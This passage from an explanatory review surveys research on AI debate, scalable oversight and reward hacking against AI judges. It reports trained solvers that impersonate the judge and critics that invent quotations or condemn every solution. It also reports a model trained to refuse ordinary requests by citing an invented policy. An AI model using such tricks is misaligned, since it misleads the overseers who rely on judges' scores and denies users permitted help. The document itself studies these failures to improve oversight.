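| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 15.7 | 14.0 | 100 | 100 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B (code) | 1.4 | −1.6 | 82 | 31 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B (code) | −0.2 | 2.3 | 67 | 53 |

Debate helped in the first three pairings, mainly by stopping the judge from approving wrong solutions. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, wrongly approved 18.3% of all the solutions it judged after consultancy and 8.3% after debate. The changes in the last two pairings could be due to chance, and the data rule out gains much larger than three to five points.

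Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions that held in the three pairings that gained and failed in the two that didn't. The critic has to be better than the judge alone at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

One programming task asked for a tree with n nodes in which the sizes of all the subtrees add up to s. The proposer's program rejected s only if s was less than n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge tried the examples in the problem and one trivial case, and approved the program. When the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge tried n = 3 and s = 3, found that the program built a tree with a total of 5, and rejected the program.

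A gpt-oss judge missed a similar opportunity. The critic warned that a program failed when n was 0. The judge replied with a table in which the program handled 0 as a special case, although the code contained no such case, and approved the program with 99% confidence.

The researchers caution that five pairings can support a hypothesis but not establish a law. The two conditions always held or failed together, so nobody can tell from these pairings whether one matters more. The three successful pairings also used the most capable models, so general ability may explain part of the pattern. Another model, Claude Opus, rated how much the judges checked, and no person verified its ratings.

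### Why one critique was enough

In the successful pairings, judges who read only the critic's opening statement agreed with judges who read the full debate on 94 to 99% of verdicts. The rebuttals had no measurable effect on the scores. For the larger Qwen pairing, a full debate used about 60,000 tokens per problem, twice as many as a single critique. Adding a second consultant instead of a critic made no significant difference for the larger Qwen pairing and lowered the smaller one's score by 5.6 points. An independent objection was evidently more useful than another argument for an answer.

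The size of the benefit depended on how well the judge did without a critic. The original judging prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and build its own tests. With a simpler prompt, the larger Qwen pairing's gain fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. With a judge as strong as the critic, it fell to 3.3, and with both changes to 1.9, which could be chance. The score after debate stayed between 0.83 and 0.85 throughout, while the consultancy score rose.

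In all three successful pairings, judges who saw the critic scored within three points of it, so the critic's ability seems to have determined how well the judges could do. This is a good result when the critic is trying to be accurate, as it was here, but it is little evidence of how judges would do with a critic that tries to mislead them.

An experiment like this also needs a reliable answer key. In earlier work on another programming test, BigCodeBench, the team had found that judges approved 90% of the solutions labelled wrong after debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. Much of the problem was the test itself. One task asked for a series of dates from a range that included both endpoints, which gives ten dates for 1 to 10 January, but the hidden test expected nine. Both debaters produced ten and the judge agreed with them, so the judge's correct verdict was counted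 as an error. Elasky and colleagues found at least one flaw in 57% of the 1,140 tasks.

### Human judges with a wrong first answer

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people on scientific and technical subjects they knew little about. The questions were 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it had paid for research into them and concluded that they weren't viable. Participants chose a statement, rated their confidence, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then answered again. The copies argued for their assigned statements in three turns of up to 100 words each.

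The researchers also asked people about the wider subject, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist, and kept roughly equal numbers with right and wrong views as judges. This let them see whether debate corrected the mistaken judges and whether it misled the others.

The five human experiments produced 507 judgments, but the main comparison between debate and consultancy involves only 172 people. In consultancy, the researchers assigned an adviser to argue for either the true or the false statement, and the judge could question the adviser. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

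| | Debate (92 judges) | Consultancy (80 judges) |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.3%) |
| Right at the end | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.8%) |
| Wrong first answers corrected | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Right first answers abandoned | 4 of 38 (11%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| Average confidence before and after (0–100) | 58 and 68 | 57 and 73 |

Consultancy, in which a judge talks to a single adviser, changed more minds than debate did, but about as often for the worse as for the better. Of the 23 changes after debate, 19 were towards the truth. Judges in consultancy also gained the most confidence, but their accuracy did not improve. Brenner et al. had suggested a possible reason in a study of jury predictions: people may feel surer after hearing one coherent side than after hearing two that conflict.

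A score of 57.6% is still low. Guessing would average 50%, and with 92 judges the margin of error runs from about 47% to 67%, so the final score alone can't show that the judges did better than chance. The improvement from 41.3% matters more. That starting score was below 50% perhaps because the researchers had made the false statements plausible. Reversing every first answer would have scored 58.7%, slightly more than the debate did, although nobody would have known to do that.

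Most of the improvement came from the 45 people with a wrong view of the wider subject. Their right answers rose from 9 to 20, though more than half of them were still wrong. As in the mock trials, hearing both sides helped most when the judge began with a bias. Carro and colleagues could also compare the answers with a known truth, as Damaska had wanted, though no subject experts had verified the statements.

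Two other groups read debates before a discussion. Including them brings the total to about 320 judges, whose accuracy rose from 48% to 59%, clearly above chance, before any discussion began. Debate corrected about 35% of these judges' wrong first answers and made about 16% of their right ones wrong. The basic finding therefore still holds, but the gain is smaller than among the 92 judges alone.

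Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a related question that the debate hadn't covered. Of these, 58.4% were right, compared with 50.6% on the different question they answered beforehand. The 58.4% isn't significantly better than chance, so it is unclear whether people learned something they could apply elsewhere.

### Several human judges

Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate and calculated how each group would have voted. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Weighting each vote by the judge's stated confidence gave 45.8% before and 65.3% afterwards, the highest final score among the human judges. After the debate, the two voting methods differed by only two correct groups out of 72.

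The vote raised accuracy by about as much as Condorcet's theorem predicts. If three independent judges are each right 59% of the time, their majority is right about 63% of the time. Part of the larger gain from voting comes from the judges' starting accuracy, which is low enough that a vote reduces it further.

After a debate, more confident judges were right more often. In two of the groups, about 61% of all judges were right, compared with 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or higher. Someone using human judges could therefore send uncertain cases for further checking. After human judges discussed a debate with each other, their average confidence rose from 66 to 71, but their accuracy barely changed, going from 63.0% to 62.2%.

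### AI judges on the same questions

AI models had much more knowledge of these subjects than the human participants did. Most of the models were right over 80% of the time before reading anything, which left fewer errors for a debate to correct.

| Judge | Right before debate (%) | Right after debate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 |
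| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Consultancy lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy too, from 84.4% to 76.6%.

To get AI judges that started with wrong answers, Carro and colleagues instructed models to hold a true or false view of the wider subject. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's average accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1%. It reinforced the view assigned to Claude Sonnet 4, raising accuracy from 91.4% to 93.4% when that view was true and lowering it from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was false. These results are hard to interpret because the researchers told each model both to maintain its view and to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons. A model that kept its wrong answer may have been unconvinced by the debate or following the instruction to maintain its view.

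Panels of AI judges showed the same conformity that Hao and colleagues found in debates without a judge. In panels of three Claude Sonnet 4 judges, a judge who disagreed with the other two after the debate changed its answer during discussion 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. Dissenters who were right gave in more often than those who were wrong. Requiring the panel to agree lowered its accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. But in panels of seven judges drawn from different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Those judges also had different invented backgrounds, so the improvement may not have come from using different models.

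### How both studies can be right

The two papers' results differ less than their titles, one of which reports that debate helps weak AI judges and the other that it doesn't. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit in two of five pairings, and Carro and colleagues found a significant benefit for GPT-5.2. Both sets of results make sense if debate helps when it gives the judge something useful that the judge didn't already have.

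In the programming and puzzle experiments, the judge could see the whole problem but often missed what was wrong with the solution. A good critic pointed to the fault, and the judge could confirm it by working through an example. In the experiments on scientific facts, the human judges lacked the facts and the debaters could supply some, such as when Concorde entered service. Most AI judges could already answer correctly on their own, so they had little to gain from the debate and could be misled by a well-argued false answer. Gemma had more to gain, but may have been too weak to tell good arguments from bad ones.

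The studies also gave their debaters different jobs. Elasky and colleagues' critic could agree with a correct solution, whereas Carro and colleagues had one debater defend a falsehood in every debate. An AI judge that already has the right answer gains little from a skilled argument for the wrong one.

The people may have still made so many mistakes, despite improving, because they could not check the claims. They were told not to consult the internet or any other source, so they could only judge which account sounded more believable. The three AI judges that benefited from a critic were right about 81 to 92% of the time after debate, though they worked on different tasks and started from a higher accuracy. Researchers could test how much checking matters by repeating the human experiment and letting half of the judges look up one claim from each debate.

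## What happens when debaters are trained to win

The critics in Elasky and colleagues' experiment were trying to be accurate, and nobody had trained them to win. But Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, and a judge that does well in a single test can do badly once a model trains against it. Suppose a judge rejects 98% of wrong answers, and most of the 2% it accepts include a confident claim to have double-checked the result. Such answers are rare in a one-off test. But a model in training earns a reward whenever it writes one, so it writes them more often, until most of its wrong answers may be ones the judge accepts. This is reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high scores by exploiting the scorer's mistakes.

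The risk is greatest in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). One model writes answers, a second model acts as judge and scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use it for work that no program can check, such as summaries and advice. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the judge's score as a sum:

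score = true quality + bias + noise.

Random noise in a judge's scores averages out over many answers, but a bias, such as a preference for long or confident answers, shifts them in the same direction every time, so a model can keep gaining by exploiting it. Asking the judge several times and averaging the scores reduces the noise but not the bias.

The resulting answers can look normal. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, gives an example from a small model trained on school mathematics. It correctly worked out that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures but added these up to 31 instead of 41, and a judge nearly five times its size accepted the answer.

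### Early evidence that an opponent helps

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to win debates against copies of itself. The debates were about short stories, and the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, could see only quotations from them. Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Training a lone consultant to persuade the same judge produced no such gain.

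Trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as they had before training, while trained consultants mostly repeated themselves. The consultants' skills were also more specific to the original judge. Across stages of training, the correlation between success with that judge and success with another model, GPT-4o, was 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants. We would expect this if the consultants had learned the original judge's biases.

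Rebuttal seems to have contributed little. The judge was right 77% of the time after debates and 75% after reading arguments from two consultants who hadn't seen each other's. Arnesen and colleagues assigned each debater its answer, so they couldn't test whether training improves the answers a model chooses for itself.

### A solver, a critic and a weaker judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran that test in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. They didn't train the judge, so it couldn't learn from its mistakes. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The model being trained could solve slightly fewer at first but soon overtook the judge. The researchers used the true answers only to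 measure the results, except in one comparison run.

In the baseline, the solver wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was right. In the debate version, a critic argued against the solution before the judge decided. The same model played solver and critic, using different prompts, and trained in both roles at once. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was its share of the votes and the critic's was the remainder, so each could gain only at the other's expense. For example, if six votes went to the solver, it received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

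To track the judge's reliability, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. If the judge accepts TP right solutions and FP wrong ones, and rejects TN wrong solutions and FN right ones, then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 63 of the right ones and 6 of the wrong ones. The judge's MCC is 0.69. If it later accepts 68 right solutions and 20 wrong ones, its MCC falls to 0.43. The solver's average reward still rises from 0.69 to 0.88, although its solutions are no better.

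When the solver trained alone, its reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell, and its accuracy peaked and then declined. The solver learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic. It did this in about 90% of cases by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all cases by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. When the solver trained with a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer and the solver's accuracy levelled off near its peak.

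Peak accuracy on new problems was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded the solver for matching the true answers. The critic therefore closed

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 45%

of the gap between training on the judge's opinion and training on the truth. This percentage is rough because the 77.3% comes from a single run. At the lower end of that run's 95% interval, 75.9%, the critic would have closed about 65% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that the peak with a critic was really higher. They add that this is overconfident, because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

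### Why stability matters more than the peak

A developer without the true answers couldn't reliably get the 72.6%, because it was a temporary peak and the judge's scores kept rising after it. With no sign from those scores of when to stop, the developer would probably train for too long and end up with a worse model. Stopping late does much less harm with a critic, which is a larger practical advantage than two points at the peak.

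Some of the stability may come from slower training, however. For debate, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, by three quarters and used only about half of each batch to train the solver. Both changes would delay reward hacking even if the critic were useless. A lone solver trained for longer at the same slow pace would make a better comparison.

A test with a weakened judge also supports debate. Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than fifty words. The judge then deteriorated fastest with a lone solver, more slowly with a critic, and most slowly when the solver could also answer the critic. When it could answer, the solver became nearly as accurate as it had with a critic and the normal judge. However, critics often invented quotations from the solution, and solvers replied with accusations in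 capital letters.

### Critics that win every case

In the first debate runs, critiques had no length limit. They grew much longer, and the critic soon won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's bias toward longer critiques. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy collapsed in these runs. If the critic wins whatever the solver writes, right and wrong solutions earn the same reward, so the solver can't learn from it.

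Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalising any excess, while letting the critic reason privately at any length. Accuracy was similar under all three limits. However, while a hundred words are plenty to point out that 5 + 8 + 28 is 41, they may be too few to explain a subtle error in a long proof, where a weak judge most needs help. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to hacking the judge unless developers restrict the players.

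Telling the critic to be honest didn't work. One prompt instructed it to confirm correct solutions and raise only errors that changed the answer. With this prompt, the critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, when it behaved just like a critic told to attack. Elasky and colleagues' critics could agree with a correct solution, but rewarding them for winning would probably train them not to.

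Brown-Cohen and Kenton reply that the critic's honesty matters only for its effect on the solver, because developers discard the critic after training. They compare the ideal critic to a defence attorney who argues a client's case whether or not the client is guilty. They admit that their own critic fell short of this ideal, using bold type and capitals and writing of catastrophic flaws.

Rewarding a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict isn't a simple solution either. Kenton and colleagues tried this in a side experiment, using the true answers to set the reward. The critic improved only slowly, although another critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. The judge's verdicts may have been too noisy, or too rarely changed by critiques, for the critic to learn from them.

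### A similar experiment with a different result

In a research update that Kenton and colleagues discuss, Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with an AI judge. The solver's accuracy rose, and with a weak judge it rose more than it did without a critic. But the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, and the judge rejected more and more of the correct ones. In a longer version of the debate, the critic learned to agree at first and then denounce the solution in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

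Kenton and colleagues blame the easy problems in Wells and colleagues' experiment, most of which the model could already solve and the judge could already mark. They think this is why Wells and colleagues had to handicap the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Wells and colleagues instead blame the rules, under which the critic always gains from a rejection and always speaks last. But both rules also applied in Kenton and colleagues' main experiment, where the judge remained reliable, so they can't be the whole explanation.

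The tight word limits and the quality of the judge are also likely reasons for the difference. Wells and colleagues saw the same behaviour with a stronger judge, but it developed more gradually. Repeating their experiment with a 100-word limit on critiques would be an easy way to tell these explanations apart.

The solver improved even though the judge got worse. Training against a judge that rejects most correct solutions can still improve the solver, as long as the judge rejects wrong ones even more often.

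### Does the critic need training too?

Gould and colleagues (2026), of the research group Arcadia Alignment, studied this without training any models. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model scored every pairing. They imitated a trained solver by drawing several solutions and keeping the one with the highest score, and a trained critic by drawing several critiques and keeping the one that lowered the solution's score the most.

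On programming problems, choosing the judge's favourite solutions lowered accuracy, which is reward hacking on a small scale. Adding an ordinary critique reversed the effect, but choosing the most damaging critique instead of an ordinary one made no significant difference. For example, a judge might give a right solution 0.80 and a wrong one 0.90. An ordinary critique might change the scores to 0.75 and 0.40, and the most damaging one to 0.65 and 0.30. The right solution wins with either critique, so choosing the more damaging one doesn't change the result.

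The main analysis covered only 28 problems, too few to detect a small benefit from better critics. Letting the solver reply raised accuracy further on programming problems and grid puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs in Lean.

Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about training the critic, because a frozen critic worked no better than no critic in their preliminary runs. The two results could both be right, since picking the best of 20 solutions applies only mild pressure, while a solver in a long training run has time to learn what a fixed critic overlooks. Arcadia Alignment also notes that its method can't detect tricks that a model learns on one question and applies to others. Such tricks seem to spread easily, since Kenton and colleagues found that rewards from the judge carried over to new problems better than rewards for true answers did. This may be because the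 same trick can fool a judge on any problem, while mathematical skills are more specific.

### What sets the pace of reward hacking

Kenton and colleagues write that reward hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model being trained. Wang asked whether the gap between judge and model matters, or only the judge's quality. Wang's experiments used 12 pairings of small models and judges, without critics. The table shows what happened to a model with half a billion parameters over 150 training steps. Initial skill is the chance that the judge scores a random right answer above a random wrong one.

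| Judge | Initial skill | Answers accepted, before and after (%) | Answers right, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.74 | 68 and 100 | 33 and 9 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.76 | 62 and 100 | 33 and 2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.76 | 60 and 91 | 33 and 11 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.83 | 59 and 94 | 33 and 21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 60 and 88 | 33 and 30 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.84 | 57 and 91 | 33 and 25 |
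| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 47 and 58 | 33 and 33 |

More skilled judges ended up less deeply fooled, with a correlation of −0.69 across the 12 pairings (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Size alone predicted poorly how deeply a judge would be fooled, as the two 7B judges show.

The evidence on speed is weaker. In one comparison, a judge six times the size of the model it was marking went from its initial rate of accepting wrong answers to halfway between that rate and 100% in about 26 steps. A more skilled judge, only five times the size of its model, took about 90. If the size gap determined the speed, the first judge should have taken at least as long as the second. But Wang concludes that 12 pairings are too few to tell whether the gap or the judge's skill explains the difference. The judges also answered yes or no without reasoning, and only one was smaller than the model it judged, so the results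 may not apply to Kenton and colleagues' setting.

### Questions without an answer key

People who train with an AI judge want to use it on questions that can't be marked automatically. Kenton and colleagues warn that a judge may find it much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one when there is no definite truth. In mathematics, a judge can redo a sum that a critic says is wrong, but it has no equivalent way to check a claim that a medical answer is too cautious.

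In one respect, though, mathematics may be harder to judge than a report. In Kenton and colleagues' study, the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, so it might still have to solve the problem itself after the critic exposed a faulty step. When the task is to write a reliable report, a proven error counts directly against the report.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training with a small judge on open-ended questions and measuring progress with a stronger judge that plays no part in training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) have already done this without a critic. They trained models on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini marking the answers against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the models' answers to separate test questions. On the medical test, the score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240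 and then fell, while the score from the training judge climbed to 72%. On the science test, the score from the stronger judge fell from 67.5% to about 46%.

Yang and colleagues also found a partial remedy that needed less compute. They ignored a random 30 to 50% of the criteria at each step so that no single trick always worked. On the science test, this raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 50.4% to about 57%, but the score still fell well below its peak. Debate should have to outperform both this method and a lone solver.

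However, a stronger judge can also be fooled, so its scores aren't a safe substitute for the truth. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained a small Llama model that earned high scores from both its training judge and a stronger one, gpt-oss-120b. The model was refusing ordinary requests, citing an invented policy that banned them, and adding a note that praised the refusal. GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training, preferred the model's creative writing to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. Something has probably gone wrong if the training judge's scores diverge from the stronger judge's, as in Yang and colleagues' experiment, but the model may have fooled both if their scores rise together.

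A convincing experiment would therefore need human markers. Researchers could train a lone solver, a solver with a frozen critic and a solver with a trained critic on the same open-ended questions, with the same learning rate and amount of training for each solver. At regular intervals, experts who don't know which model wrote which answer would mark a random sample, with time to look up sources. Some tasks could include facts available to the researchers but not to the training judge, such as errors planted in documents a model has to summarise. The researchers should compare the models both at their peaks and at the end of training. If debate works beyond mathematics, the marks for the solver with a trained critic should hold steady after the lone solver's marks have begun to fall.
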